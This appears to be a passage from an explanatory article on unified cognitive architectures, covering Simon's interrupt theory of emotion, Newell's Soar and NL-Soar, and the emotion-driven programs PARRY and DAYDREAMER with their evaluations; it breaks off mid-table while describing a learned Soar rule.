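# Unified cognitive architectures: attempts to join language, goals and emotion in one AI system

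## What a unified cognitive architecture is, and what Simon asked of one

A unified cognitive architecture is a design for a single computer system in which perception, memory, language and the pursuit of goals all use the same underlying mechanisms, instead of a separate program for each task. Some designs also include emotion. Researchers began developing such systems in the early 1980s, partly to explain the human mind and partly to build machines with a similar breadth of ability. Some of the ideas behind them date from the 1960s, when each program still handled only one kind of task. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, colleagues at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, set much of the agenda. In 1967 Simon proposed how goals and emotions might steer a mind that processes information, and in 1990 Newell argued that psychology was ready for theories of the whole mind. The systems that now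 handle language best are neural networks that learned from text. They came from neither proposal, and their makers did not set out to model a mind.

### Fixed machinery and changeable knowledge

The word "architecture" comes from computer engineering. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, start from an ordinary digital computer. Its processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into a basic operation, such as addition, and the location of the data, and then carries out the operation. This cycle is fixed, so the program in memory determines whether the machine computes statistics, plays games, edits manuscripts or runs machine tools. A cognitive architecture is the counterpart of the hardware. It is a fixed set of memories, processes and control rules that produces behaviour across many tasks once a person or a learning process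 adds knowledge.

The term is still used this way. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) cites a definition from the Institute for Creative Technologies that describes an architecture as a hypothesis about the fixed structures of a mind, natural or artificial, and about how they work together with knowledge and skills. An architecture in this sense is a claim that evidence can count against.

That evidence is hard to get because what a person does also depends on the goal, the task and the person's knowledge. If the architecture did its job perfectly, an observer could predict behaviour from those alone. In practice the architecture also affects behaviour, through memory errors, slips of the tongue and limits on speed, and Newell and colleagues regard much of psychology as the study of these effects. They also concede that the programs running on an architecture hide its own effects, and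 that comparing two architectures is extremely difficult. For example, a system may hold a sensible conversation because of its fixed mechanisms or because somebody wrote rules for that one conversation.

Many hand-built architectures, in which people wrote the mechanisms and most of the knowledge, store their know-how as production rules. These are if-then rules that act when their conditions match the contents of working memory, the small store of what the system is currently dealing with. Simon (1992), in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, gives the example of a doctor. Certain symptoms trigger a diagnosis, which then triggers recall of the prognosis and suitable treatments. A rule's conditions can include a goal, so a rule about treatment does not act while the doctor is cooking dinner. Each rule that acts can change working memory, and therefore which rule acts next.

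A language model acquires its knowledge differently. It is a neural network that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to make it useful. What it learns is stored in numerical weights, which nobody can simply read as a list of rules. Developers increasingly seek improvements through the further training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes newer systems that use extra computing power to generate intermediate steps before a final answer, with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. A language-model agent is a program that lets such a model act over many steps, with added memory, tools and control code. Whoever writes that code must decide when the agent should drop one goal for another, the problem Simon took up in 1967.

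### Neisser's complaint

By the early 1960s Newell, Simon and their colleagues had programs that proved theorems in logic, solved puzzles and played chess. Newell then concentrated on the inflexibilities that kept these programs from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024).

*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) reports the psychologist Ulric Neisser's 1963 argument that human thinking has three features that no existing or planned program shared. Thinking always takes place within a process of growth and development, and contributes to it. It begins in close association with emotions and feelings, and never quite loses that association. Almost everything people do serves several motives at once.

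Simon agreed that development played little part in the programs of the day and emotion almost none, and that most of them worked towards one top-level goal. He set out to show that a theory of the same general kind could accommodate emotion and multiple motives, and he left development to another paper. His subject was human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers, and he presented no new program.

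Affect is the general word for what Neisser found missing. In *The field of Affective Computing*, Gratch (2021) uses the term to include emotions, which tend to be short, strong and directed at a particular event, and moods, which are weaker, last longer and have no specific trigger. It also includes attitudes towards things and dispositions, such as anxiousness, that can persist for years.

### One thing at a time

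Simon's first assumption is that the central nervous system works serially, doing only a few things at once. To make this precise, he measures time in units of about a tenth of a second, roughly the duration of the simplest reflex, and content in chunks, which are single familiar items such as a digit or a short word. In a tenth of a second, mental processes affect only a few chunks, perhaps seven, out of everything in memory. Anything interesting takes far longer; memorising a pair of nonsense syllables can take 30 seconds, and not much else happens in the meantime.

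Simon's case for serial processing rests partly on the familiar evidence that attention has a narrow span and partly on an engineering argument. Suppose two components run in parallel, and each depends on results that the other leaves in a shared memory. Each must then track how recently the other updated that memory, and the more often they interact, the tighter the timing has to be. They therefore need a coordinator, which will itself work serially. Simon remarks that a person can pat his head while rubbing his stomach only under a supervising program. The argument applies to parts that depend heavily on one another and leaves room for parallel work at lower levels. By 1992 Simon accepted that models of networks of neurons would have to be largely parallel, and he claimed seriality only for events lasting hundreds of milliseconds or more, where attention is the bottleneck.

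The obvious way to run a serial processor is with a hierarchy of routines. "Walk to the 1400 block" calls "walk the length of a block", which alternates left and right steps until the block ends. The top routine then calls "cross an intersection", and repeats the two until the walker arrives. An interpreter works down from the top routine to a step it can execute immediately, keeping its place at every level. Every step serves the goal at the top, so the behaviour is single-minded, as Neisser had complained.

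Even this machine needs some way to stop, and Simon lists four. A routine may end through achievement, when it has found the proof or the checkmate. It may satisfice, Simon's term for accepting a result that is good enough, such as a chess move that wins at least a pawn. It may end through impatience, when a set time has run out, and perhaps take the best option found so far. Or it may end through discouragement, when it has tried a given set of methods and all have failed. Impatience and discouragement are stopping rules here rather than moods, and problem-solving programs already used rules of this kind.

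Several goals can share the processor by queuing, each starting when the routine before it ends. A need or drive, meaning an internal quantity that the organism tries to keep within bounds, gives rise to a goal such as finding food, which waits if the processor is busy. This works as long as the needs together take up only a small fraction of the available time. If need *i* returns every *Tᵢ* hours and takes *tᵢ* hours to satisfy, the sum of *tᵢ*/*Tᵢ* over all needs has to stay well below 1. Each goal must also arise early enough, so hunger has to set in while the body still has enough reserves to last as long as the search for food is likely to take. A fixed timetable can replace the queue for needs that recur regularly, such as sleep.

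A single goal can also include many conditions. Simon's example is a gentleman at dinner who wants his beef cooked and honestly paid for, and who has dressed for the occasion. His goal could be described equally well as dining in his dinner jacket or as satisfying his hunger. Chess programs of the time already weighed the safety of their pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's mobility when choosing a move. Simon concludes that if programs looked single-minded, it was mainly because their criteria were too simple. He therefore explains multiple motives without using emotion.

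### Emotion as an interrupt

A system that puts each new goal in a queue may respond too late when the environment sets deadlines. The delay does no harm in a mild environment but may be fatal in front of a moving car. Simon therefore adds an interrupt, a signal that stops current processing so that the system can handle something urgent. A process must watch for urgent conditions more or less continuously, either alongside the main work or in rapid alternation with it. That process must also be able to set the current program aside, either permanently or until the emergency is over. EPAM, Edward Feigenbaum's simulation of rote learning, already had a rudimentary interrupt, which let it stop working on one syllable when the apparatus turned to show the next.

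Interrupts come from sudden events in the surroundings, from urgent bodily needs, and from memory, as when a thought brings on anxiety. For example, an agent is writing a letter when its need for food begins to rise. In this scheme, a drive grows with the hours of deprivation and becomes urgent above a threshold. Hunger is still below its threshold, so the goal of eating joins the queue instead of interrupting the letter. When the letter is good enough, the writing routine ends by satisficing, and the interpreter starts on the goal of eating. The agent walks to the kitchen, opens the cupboard and looks for bread.

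Then something crashes to the floor behind the agent. The noise is intense and unexpected, and stimuli with these two properties are the most likely to register. The watching process halts the search for bread and sets up a new hierarchy of goals, with "find out what that was and get clear of it" at the top. The cause turns out to be a fallen pan. The new routine has achieved its aim, so it ends and the search for bread resumes. If the agent had kept writing for another day, hunger would have crossed its threshold and interrupted the letter without any noise.

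In a person, the crash would also make the heart beat faster and cause a feeling of fright. Simon identifies emotion with the interruption and treats the arousal and the feeling as its effects. He cites physiological work in which sudden, intense stimuli disrupted the brain's electrical rhythms and aroused the autonomic nervous system, which mobilises the body's energy. He infers that the change in the brain comes first, because animals still display emotion normally after substantial damage to the connections between the brain and the autonomic nervous system.

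In Simon's theory, most interruptions are useful. A trained soldier who hears aircraft approaching, for example, begins a long, well-organised series of actions. Emotion becomes disruptive when the stimulus persists and keeps interrupting the response to it. Practice reduces the need for interruption. An unskilled cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled one follows a single program that covers both talking and balancing. Simon also uses interruption to explain why social life is emotional, since other people are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings. He admits that the theory makes no definite prediction about how this changes as a person grows up, because people learn both to notice more social signals that call for interruption and to anticipate them, and these have opposite effects.

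Simon makes more definite predictions about learning. If motivation works by directing attention, a hungry rat in a maze can learn where it will get a shock, even though the shock has nothing to do with food. A hungrier rat should be harder to interrupt, and so should learn less about the shock.

*Computationally Modeling Human Emotion* describes an emotional reaction caught on film by chance. Marsella and Gratch were filming a rehearsal in Los Angeles when a dove flew in through a window. One actor looked surprised, backed away and readied her umbrella as a weapon, then turned to help the bird, which had become caught in a colleague's hair. Her goals went from flight to fight to rescue in about 2.6 seconds. Marsella and Gratch see Simon's interrupt at work in this, though they warn that the event was uncontrolled and so can't be analysed rigorously. The interrupt explains why she dropped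 the rehearsal, but not why her fear of the bird gave way to concern for its safety.

Appraisal theories address that question, and they became the dominant basis for computer models of emotion. An appraisal is a judgement of an event against one's goals, such as whether it is relevant, wanted, expected or controllable. Different patterns of judgements lead to different emotions. In Gratch's example, a bad situation tends to produce fear if it seems out of one's control and anger if it seems controllable. On this account, the actor's emotion changed because she first judged the bird to be a threat and then a victim.

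### What Simon left out

Simon set aside subjective feeling as well as development. He assumed that feelings arise from internal signals of bodily arousal and said that he would largely ignore them. He also doubted that his theory covered intense aesthetic emotion, such as a listener may feel during a piece of music, where nothing has been interrupted. Moods and lasting dispositions also fit the theory poorly, since they need not interrupt anything.

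Simon's paper hardly discusses language. A speaker in one example watches the listeners' faces and tries to please or impress them while informing them, and the cyclist in another chats. Simon treats talk in both cases as one more activity for the processor to schedule. A designer could use his theory to decide when a system should stop talking, but it does not explain how a mind finds words or understands a sentence.

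### Newell's call and Simon's reservations

Newell had long been unhappy with piecemeal psychology. Newell (1972) accepted the phenomena that experimenters kept finding, but observed that psychologists organised their inquiries around usually binary oppositions, such as nature versus nurture or serial versus parallel. He set out his alternative in eight William James Lectures at Harvard in 1987. *Allen Newell*, in This Could Be Important, describes the lectures as an attempt to turn the comparison of mind and computer from a metaphor into a scientific model. Simon had tried out his theory of emotion in the same lecture series in 1963.

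Newell's lectures led to the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). Its premise is that a single system produces all behaviour: "It is one mind that minds them all." A theory of only one part therefore has a problem from the start, even if the mind has many parts. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) wrote that psychology had collected a great many reliable regularities and small theories and badly needed to integrate them. He argued his case using Soar, an architecture built on production rules. He applied it to typing, memory, logic puzzles, verifying sentences and following instructions, among other tasks, and acknowledged that the treatments varied in depth. He presented Soar as an example of a unified theory and wrote that the field needed several rival attempts.

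Emotion is not on that list of phenomena, nor is it among the requirements for an architecture that Newell and colleagues had drawn up in 1989, although those include language, development and life in a social community. So a theory could meet all the 1989 requirements and still be open to Neisser's complaint about feelings.

Critics questioned the premise of a unified theory more than its omissions. Suppes (1992), in *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, suggested that cognition may consist of many distinct modules, with language learning a strong candidate. Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, judged that Newell had not overcome the problems of psychology's grand theories of the 1930s. They also raised the problem of irrelevant specification, which arises because a running program must settle many details that the psychological theory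 leaves open. They did not think this ruled out unified theories.

Simon was also wary of unified theories and preferred "models of middle range", each of which explains one broad kind of performance, such as problem solving, verbal learning or medical diagnosis. He understood the aim of unified theories as showing how one control structure could handle every cognitive process, and he suggested calling them theories of the control of cognition. He noted that even physics consists of hundreds of pages of theory about specific phenomena, with a few general frameworks holding them together rather shakily.

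His own 1967 theory had been a theory of control in this sense. For language he pointed to separate programs. Novak's ISAAC read physics problems in English, formed an internal picture of each situation, and derived and solved the equations. Siklóssy's ZBIE took in simple sentences paired with diagrams of the scenes they described. It learned what the words stood for, then composed grammatical sentences about new scenes made up of familiar kinds of objects. Simon held that ZBIE understood sentences such as "The dog chases the cat" because the words referred to things in the diagrams.

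## PARRY and DAYDREAMER: early programs driven by emotion

Simon's 1967 theory did not include a program. By 1971, Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, had built PARRY, a program that used simulated emotions to select its replies. It simulated a man with paranoia in typed interviews with psychiatrists. In the 1980s, Erik Mueller and Michael Dyer at the University of California, Los Angeles, built DAYDREAMER, in which emotions also determined what the program worked on when nobody was typing. Both programs produced readable English, but language was the weakest part of each.

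### Fear, anger and mistrust in PARRY

In *Artificial Paranoia*, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) gave their program the history of an imaginary patient, a single 28-year-old post office clerk who bets on horses. He once beat up a bookie who had not paid him, then remembered that bookies have underworld friends, and now believes the Mafia is out to get him. He is sensitive about his looks, family, religion, education and sex life. He wants to tell his story, but only to someone who seems safe.

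The theory behind the program is that a paranoid person searches whatever other people say for signs of malice. A physical threat raises fear. An attempt to humiliate or control the person raises anger. Mistrust rises with either. All three variables run from 0 to 20, and each provocative remark moves fear or anger a fixed fraction *r* of the way to the top:

new level = old level + *r* × (20 − old level)

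An insult with an *r* of 0.4 raises anger from 0 to 8, but from 10 only to 14, so repeated insults add less and less. After every exchange, anger falls by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by 0.05. If nothing else provokes the program, an anger level of 8 disappears after eight exchanges, while the same level of fear lasts for about 27. Mistrust hardly falls within one interview, and each rise in fear or anger also raises the minimum level to which mistrust can fall. Colby and his co-workers chose these numbers somewhat arbitrarily, to suit one hypothetical patient.

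PARRY checks each remark, in a fixed order, for a hint that the patient is mentally ill, a reference to the Mafia, a sensitive subject, a "flare" (a topic connected with the delusion) and a comment on how the two speakers regard each other. Any of these overrides the current topic, much as an interrupt does in Simon's theory. If PARRY finds none, its emotion levels determine the kind of reply. When fear is high, it answers a question by asking suspiciously why the interviewer wants to know. When anger is high and fear is not, it ignores the remark and attacks the interviewer. It tries to give an ordinary answer only when both are fairly low.

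In one sample interview, PARRY's fear was too high for it to discuss the Mafia. The interviewer suggested that the patient might be paranoid, and PARRY accused him of wanting to keep it in the hospital. He replied that mentally ill people should be in hospital, and PARRY predicted that he would try electric shocks. When he denied this, the program typed "Bye" and ended the interview. A compliment lowers all three of PARRY's levels if mistrust is low or moderate, but raises anger if mistrust is high.

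### Reading by keyword

PARRY looked for combinations of words, such as "you" or "your" with "work" or "occupation", without using a grammar, and retrieved a reply stored under the matching topic. To stop the program from confusing "Where do your parents live?" with "Where do you live?", the programmers put parents ahead of residence in the list of topics, so the program checked for parents first. Nearly all the replies were whole sentences written in advance, but a few had a gap that the program filled with the relevant word.

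Paranoia suited this method unusually well because a person with a fixed suspicion may ignore context and keep returning to one subject, and the program could do the same when it didn't understand something. Its flare topics, which included betting, bookies and gangsters, formed a network leading towards the Mafia. When an interviewer asked whether the bookie had got even, PARRY could not interpret the question. It moved to the next topic and typed that no one has any power over gangsters, which looks like an evasive answer.

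A later version separated reading English from choosing a reply. According to Colby (1974), in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, the reading module turned each remark into a more abstract pattern and looked for a full or partial match, skipping words it did not need. The reply then depended on beliefs and intentions as well as emotions, and on a running estimate of how competent and helpful the interviewer was. The replies were still ready-made. Colby gave particular weight to the objection that the paranoid sound of these sentences might account for the whole effect without any theory of emotion. He answered that a program still needs rules for choosing among them.

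### What the psychiatrists could and couldn't tell

Of the first 25 psychiatrists to interview PARRY, 23 judged it paranoid, and the other two thought it was brain-damaged because of its trouble with language. Colby's group considered these interviews too informal to count as a test.

*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes a stricter test, in which eight psychiatrists each interviewed a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia and a version of PARRY, both by teletype. A computer relayed the messages to hide hesitations and typing speed. The psychiatrists knew that a computer was relaying the messages, but not that one of the patients might be a program. They rated each reply, and the patient overall, for paranoia on a scale from 0 to 9. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts by post. Weber helped PARRY by correcting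 the interviewers' spelling before their remarks reached it.

Of the 41 judges, 15 rated PARRY as more paranoid than the patient, 20 rated the patient as more paranoid, and six rated them equally. Colby and colleagues took this fairly even split as evidence of a good simulation. But the totals combine two versions of the program that erred in opposite directions. The strong version had delusions about the Mafia and quickly rising emotions, and 11 judges rated it as more paranoid than the patient while two rated it as less. The weak version had no delusions and slower emotions, and four judges rated it as more paranoid than the patient while 18 rated it as less. So most judges rated each version differently from a real patient. The test better supports a narrower claim, that the programmers could raise or lower the apparent severity of the paranoia. It also showed that the typed format did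 not create the impression of paranoia, since transcripts of patients without paranoia received ratings of almost zero.

In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (1972), Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer program, and asked which one. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. When they repeated the test with 100 members of a society of computer scientists, 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both results are consistent with guessing. However, the judges could not ask their own questions, and the original interviewers had not been trying to expose a machine. Colby and Hilf wrote that PARRY would fail if people expert in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

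Their next experiment weakened the result much further. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought*, built RANDOM-PARRY, which typed PARRY's sentences in random order whatever the interviewer said. Of the 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of patients, 34 identified the machine correctly, again no better than chance. A program that neither read its input nor simulated emotion did as well as PARRY, so the 1972 result can't count as evidence for Colby's theory. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking judges to identify the machine was too coarse a test.

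More detailed ratings did show differences. Raters judged PARRY angrier, more mistrustful and more bizarre than the patients, and worse at understanding language. The patients seemed more deluded, averaging 3.06 against PARRY's 1.51 on the 0–9 scale. On thought disorder, RANDOM-PARRY averaged 5.94 and PARRY 3.78, while the patients compared with RANDOM-PARRY averaged 2.99, so choosing replies by rule did make the program more coherent. But the difference between PARRY and RANDOM-PARRY in failure to understand language was not statistically significant. Raters scored the later version's comprehension slightly higher, at 5.48 against 5.25 before, while patients scored 7.42.

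None of these comparisons isolated the effect of the emotions. Doing so would have required a version of PARRY with the same keywords and sentences but with fear, anger and mistrust held constant. The weak and strong versions come closest, but they differed in their delusions as well as their emotional settings.

### Goals and feelings in stories

Robert Abelson, a psychologist who helped Colby's group design its tests, also studied how people understand stories. Stories leave most of their logic unstated. If a hungry woman picks up a restaurant guide, a reader has to infer that she wants to eat, that a restaurant would serve this goal, and that the guide will help her find one. To address this, Abelson and the computer scientist Roger Schank classified goals, such as satisfying a recurring need or preserving something one already has, and the plans that serve them in *Scripts, Plans, Goals,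 and Understanding* (1977). They added scripts, which are stock sequences of events such as a restaurant meal, and themes, such as being in love, which give rise to goals.

Dyer's earlier program BORIS, which read short stories and answered questions about them, extended this approach to feelings. Characters feel good when their goals succeed and bad when those goals fail. If someone else caused the failure, the bad feeling becomes anger at that person. BORIS used these links to follow the characters' emotions, while DAYDREAMER applied them to its own goals, and the resulting emotions affected what it did next.

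### How DAYDREAMER chose what to think about

Mueller and Dyer argue in *Towards a Computational Theory of Human Daydreaming* (1985) that daydreaming helps people rehearse plans, learn from failures, find creative ideas and regulate their emotions. Their program, DAYDREAMER, has two modes. In performance mode it acts in a simulated world that a user describes to it, and in daydreaming mode it imagines events until somebody interrupts it.

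DAYDREAMER has personal goals, including health, food, friendship, love, self-esteem and achievement. A goal tree ranks them by current importance, and when two conflict, the program pursues the more important one. The ranking can change. Someone who loves his job may imagine that following a partner abroad ends badly, while someone tired of the job may imagine finding a better one there.

DAYDREAMER imagines events using a planner, which works back from a goal to actions that would achieve it. Unlike ordinary planners, this one can relax constraints and allow unrealistic steps, to a degree that depends on the purpose of the daydream. Some earlier planners also ignored constraints for a time, but they did so to shorten the search for a solution. In DAYDREAMER, relaxing constraints may lengthen the search because it opens up many fanciful possibilities. Mueller and Dyer accept this because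 some of those possibilities may prove useful later.

Like some much later agents, the planner also draws on an episodic memory, a store of particular experiences that includes daydreams as well as real events. The program files each episode under the emotions involved and an abstract plot, such as retaliation, so that it can retrieve the episode when a new situation has the same plot.

Emotions connect these parts in a loop. A failed goal produces a negative emotion, which activates a control goal (a goal about what to imagine). The planner then produces a daydream to satisfy that goal. Imagined successes and failures cause emotions as real ones do, and those emotions may activate further control goals. DAYDREAMER's emotions interrupt one activity in favour of another, as in Simon's theory, but they also determine the content of the thoughts that follow.

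In the version of DAYDREAMER that Mueller later released as free software (*DAYDREAMER goal-based agent*), emotion sets priorities. Each active goal has a motivating emotion with a numerical strength. The program does one unit of planning at a time on the goal with the strongest emotion, skipping any that are on hold. In the sample run, the goal of finding a partner has a strength of 0.9 but is on hold, so the program works on the goal of being entertained, which has a strength of 0.6, and plans a trip to the cinema.

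### An evening at the Nuart Theater

The 1985 paper follows one example throughout. A man goes alone to the Nuart Theater and happens to sit near an actress he has long had a crush on. They talk, and he is embarrassed when she mentions a well-known director whose name he does not recognise. He asks her to have a drink after the film, but she has other plans.

The evening contains two failures. Not recognising the name damages the man's standing with her and produces embarrassment. The refusal produces disappointment and a sense of rejection. It also produces anger, because another person caused it.

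Embarrassment activates failure reversal, a control goal to find a way the failure could have been avoided. The planner keeps relaxation low, since the program would learn nothing from an impossible remedy. Disappointment can also lead to failure reversal. Imagining a better outcome is pleasant at first but then makes the real one hurt more, which is why the man regrets not asking for the actress's telephone number. A related control goal, success reversal, is to imagine how something that went well might have failed.

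Disappointment also activates rationalisation, which searches for a reason why the failure was acceptable. The planner can generate a scenario in which the actress said yes and this led to something worse, or one in which her refusal led to something better, such as meeting a more beautiful actress in a bar. It can also attribute the failure to bad luck or another outside cause. Any of these weakens the bad feeling.

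In DAYDREAMER, anger activates the goal of revenge, and imagining revenge replaces the bad feeling with a pleasant one. Planning constraints are loose for this goal, so the man can become a film star in the daydream without the program having to work out how.

Preparation, the remaining control goal, involves imagining future events that already arouse emotion. Mueller and Dyer describe a friend who nearly went into anaphylactic shock after a bee sting. For a year afterwards, the friend kept imagining being stung again, at the beach or at home alone, with the sting kit out of reach or the telephone out of order. Each time, the friend worked out what to do. In the Nuart example, the man imagines asking the actress out again and notices that he has no way to phone her.

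### What people imagined and what the program printed

Mueller and Dyer compiled the evening at the Nuart and the daydreams that follow it from several people's reports, not from DAYDREAMER's output. They also printed an abbreviated trace of the program as it ran in June 1985, which has the actress Debra Winger in the leading role and differs considerably from the edited account.

| Emotion and control goal | Composite of people's daydreams | Program in June 1985 |
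|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment, failure reversal | He pretends to know the director, and resolves to read up before the next film | Not among the daydreams it generated |
| Disappointment, failure reversal | He gets her number and later a date, then decides she was out of his league anyway | Looks for a way to contact her and stores a rule about telephone numbers |
| Disappointment, rationalisation | He drops his work to follow her to France, grows unfulfilled and loses her | Goes to Paris, loses its job and feels "a bit displeased" |
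| Anger, revenge | He becomes more famous than she is, dates her and leaves her | Studies acting, turns her down and feels pleased |

The trace begins when a user types that DAYDREAMER is near Winger. The program asks her out, and the user types her refusal. One rule turns the failed goal into a negative emotion, which the program expresses as feeling displeased, and another activates rationalisation. The planner then builds a scenario in which she accepted. The program retrieves an episode in which another actress, Jodie Foster, worked in Paris, and applies it to Winger. In the scenario, DAYDREAMER would have to follow her to Paris to keep the relationship and would lose its job as a result. This makes the refusal seem less bad, and a further rule reduces the negative emotion.

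Anger and the revenge daydream follow. The program then tries to reverse the original failure and gets stuck, because contacting Winger requires a telephone number it does not have. It records that future plans of this kind require knowing the number. When the user places it near Winger again, it asks for her number. The program has learned from an imagined event, though Mueller and Dyer demonstrated this in only one further encounter.

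The paper also describes a more ambitious use of memory. After an interviewer turned him down for a job, a man imagined becoming a company president and refusing to hire the interviewer. That old daydream has the same plot as the Nuart refusal, so DAYDREAMER could adapt it into a new daydream where the man is an influential director and the actress comes to him for a part. The running program did not yet generate this daydream, and the Paris episode shows only a smaller transfer of the same kind.

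### Rules and English written by hand

Unlike PARRY, which retrieved whole sentences, DAYDREAMER generated its sentences from internal structures. It represented a concept such as going to Paris as a small formal structure containing a type of action and the person performing it, and a generator turned that structure into simple English. Its input was more restricted. The 1985 program accepted set phrases about the situation, and the demonstration did not require it to interpret unfamiliar wording.

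A tutorial by Mueller for the released version shows how much work even one new interest required. To give the program the goal of writing code, the user defines three types of concept and an object (a file to download), adds the new need to a list, and writes three rules and two procedures for producing English. One rule sets the strength of the resulting emotion at 0.6. The program then prints that it feels interested in hacking some code, downloads the file in its simulated world, and prints that it feels pleased. The same machinery handles the new goal without modification, as a general architecture should. But someone has to write the concepts, the rules and the words to express them for every new subject.

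Unlike Colby, Mueller and Dyer report no test with outside judges. They did not ask people to compare the program's daydreams with human ones, or measure whether the order of its emotions matched anyone's experience. Suitable human data would have been difficult but possible to collect. Psychologists had already given volunteers beepers that sounded at random times, prompting them to write down what had just been on their minds. Mueller and Dyer also left mental imagery and conscious feeling out of their theory.

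## Soar and language comprehension as problem solving

DAYDREAMER used separate procedures for planning and for producing English. Soar treats understanding a word as a problem, which it solves with the same mechanisms it uses to stack blocks or plan a route. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1980s, and Newell used it to argue for unified theories of the mind. Soar's language system, NL-Soar, grew into a detailed model of how people read sentences, including some they misread.

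### Operators and the decision cycle

Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of states and operators that turn one state into another. When a robot has to build a tower of toy blocks, each arrangement of the blocks is a state, and moving a block is an operator. Operators can also be internal steps, such as adding two numbers or recalling a fact. Newell and Simon had already treated tasks as searches in their programs of the 1950s.

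Soar stores its know-how as production rules, but it acts by choosing among operators rather than among the rules themselves. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, divides the knowledge about an operator among rules that propose it, rules that evaluate it and rules that apply it. All the rules that match working memory act in parallel. If the robot could lift any of three blocks off the block beneath, a proposal rule acts three times, proposing an operator for each block. An evaluation rule may then reject an operator that would take a block off the half-built tower. Once Soar has selected an operator, an application rule sends the command to the robot's arm.

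Soar runs in a decision cycle. It first copies new perceptions into working memory. Rules that propose and evaluate operators then act in waves until nothing changes. A fixed procedure compares the resulting preferences, such as "A is better than B" or "reject C", and selects one operator. Application rules carry it out, and Soar sends any commands to the outside world. Only one operator runs at a time in a given state, so Soar is serial at roughly the level where Simon thought the mind was serial, but the rules below that level work in parallel.

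Soar keeps an operator proposal only while its conditions hold. When an obstacle comes within range of a moving robot, the proposal to go forward disappears, and a different operator can take over. Because Soar matches its rules against new input in every cycle, it performs some of the functions of Simon's interrupt without a separate monitoring process, though someone still has to write the rules that rank avoiding a car above finishing a letter.

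### Impasses and chunking

Soar reaches an impasse when its rules do not settle what to do. It may have no operator to consider, or several and no way to choose between them. Or it may have selected an operator, such as fetching an object from another room, that no rule can carry out directly. Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a separate workspace in which it looks for the missing knowledge. The same decision cycle runs there with its own operators, and another impasse creates another substate below it.

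A robot that has to reach a distant room could start by entering either of two neighbouring ones. No rule favours either, so Soar reaches an impasse. In the substate, it simulates each move, checks which one leaves the robot closer to its destination, and creates a preference for that move. The preference breaks the tie, and Soar deletes the substate. A change in the outside world can also end an impasse. In Laird's example, a robot is choosing among several blocks when a person takes away all but one. The robot no longer has a choice to make, so the substate disappears.

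A Soar agent plans in a substate, without a planning module, when it has some knowledge of what its actions do. Planning takes many cycles to reach a decision that matching rules would have made in one.

Chunking reduces that work. Whenever a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and finds which facts in the original situation they depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In the robot's case, the rule might create a preference for one doorway whenever the robot is in this room and has that destination. The conditions don't include the colour of the walls, because the reasoning never used it. The next time the situation arises, the new rule applies immediately and prevents the impasse.

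Chunking works only on reasoning that would give the same result each time, so Soar does not chunk decisions that depend on numerical preferences, which it adjusts by trial and error when it learns from rewards. A larger restriction is that chunking can store only conclusions the agent has reached, whether by its own reasoning or with outside information.

### One to three operators per word

An adult understands 200 to 300 words a minute, which leaves 200 to 300 milliseconds for each. Newell, treating Soar as a theory of the human mind, estimated that a single deliberate act takes roughly 100 milliseconds. Lehman, Lewis and Newell, in *Integrating Knowledge Sources in Language Comprehension*, conclude that a reader has time for only one to three operators per word. Understanding a word may require its possible meanings, the grammar of the sentence so far, general knowledge, and a record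 of who or what the sentence is about, so a reader who consulted these one after another would fall behind.

Programmers had two ways to organise this knowledge. They could arrange it in a pipeline, with grammar first and meaning afterwards. Such a system is fairly easy to build and extend, but the grammar stage produces many analyses that a little knowledge of meaning would have ruled out. The number of possible analyses can grow exponentially even with common constructions, such as a string of prepositional phrases. Programmers could instead combine all the knowledge in one step, but they would then have to foresee every point at which each kind of knowledge matters, and inconsistencies would appear as the grammar grew. Lehman and her co-authors knew of no system that had attempted full integration.

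In NL-Soar, people write each kind of knowledge separately, and chunking combines them. The first time the system meets a word in a new kind of context, it works through the separate stores slowly. Afterwards it has a rule that applies all that knowledge in one step.

### How NL-Soar reads "The barber is rich"

NL-Soar builds two structures as it reads. The utterance model links the words by their grammatical relations, and the situation model represents what the sentence describes. When the system reaches "rich", the utterance model contains "the barber is", with an open place after the verb, and the situation model contains one object, the barber.

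In the Comprehension space, the highest of four problem spaces, Soar selects an operator for comprehending "rich". No rule can apply the operator in this context, so Soar reaches an impasse and moves down to the Language space. An operator there retrieves two senses of the word, one for food and one for wealthy people. Soar proposes a link between each sense and the verb "is". It has no reason to prefer either link, so it arbitrarily tries the food sense first.

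The link has to pass two tests in the Constraint space. It passes the word-order test because the verb comes before its complement. The other test is whether this sense of "rich" suits a barber, which the Constraint space lacks the knowledge to decide. This causes another impasse, which leads to the Semantics space, where general knowledge and the situation model are available. The link fails because the situation model has no barber who is rich in the culinary sense, and general knowledge provides no way for a person to be rich in that sense.

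Soar then tries the second sense. Word order passes again. The situation model doesn't yet contain a wealthy barber either, but general knowledge allows a person to be wealthy, so this link succeeds. Soar adds "rich" to the utterance model, and a further operator marks the barber as wealthy in the situation model. The top-level operator has now done its job, and chunking stores new rules for it. In simplified form, with the kind of knowledge behind each line, one of them reads:

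| | Part of the rule | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| IF | the current word is "rich" | lexical |
| | a verb is still waiting for its complement | syntactic |
| | the subject of that verb is a person | semantic |
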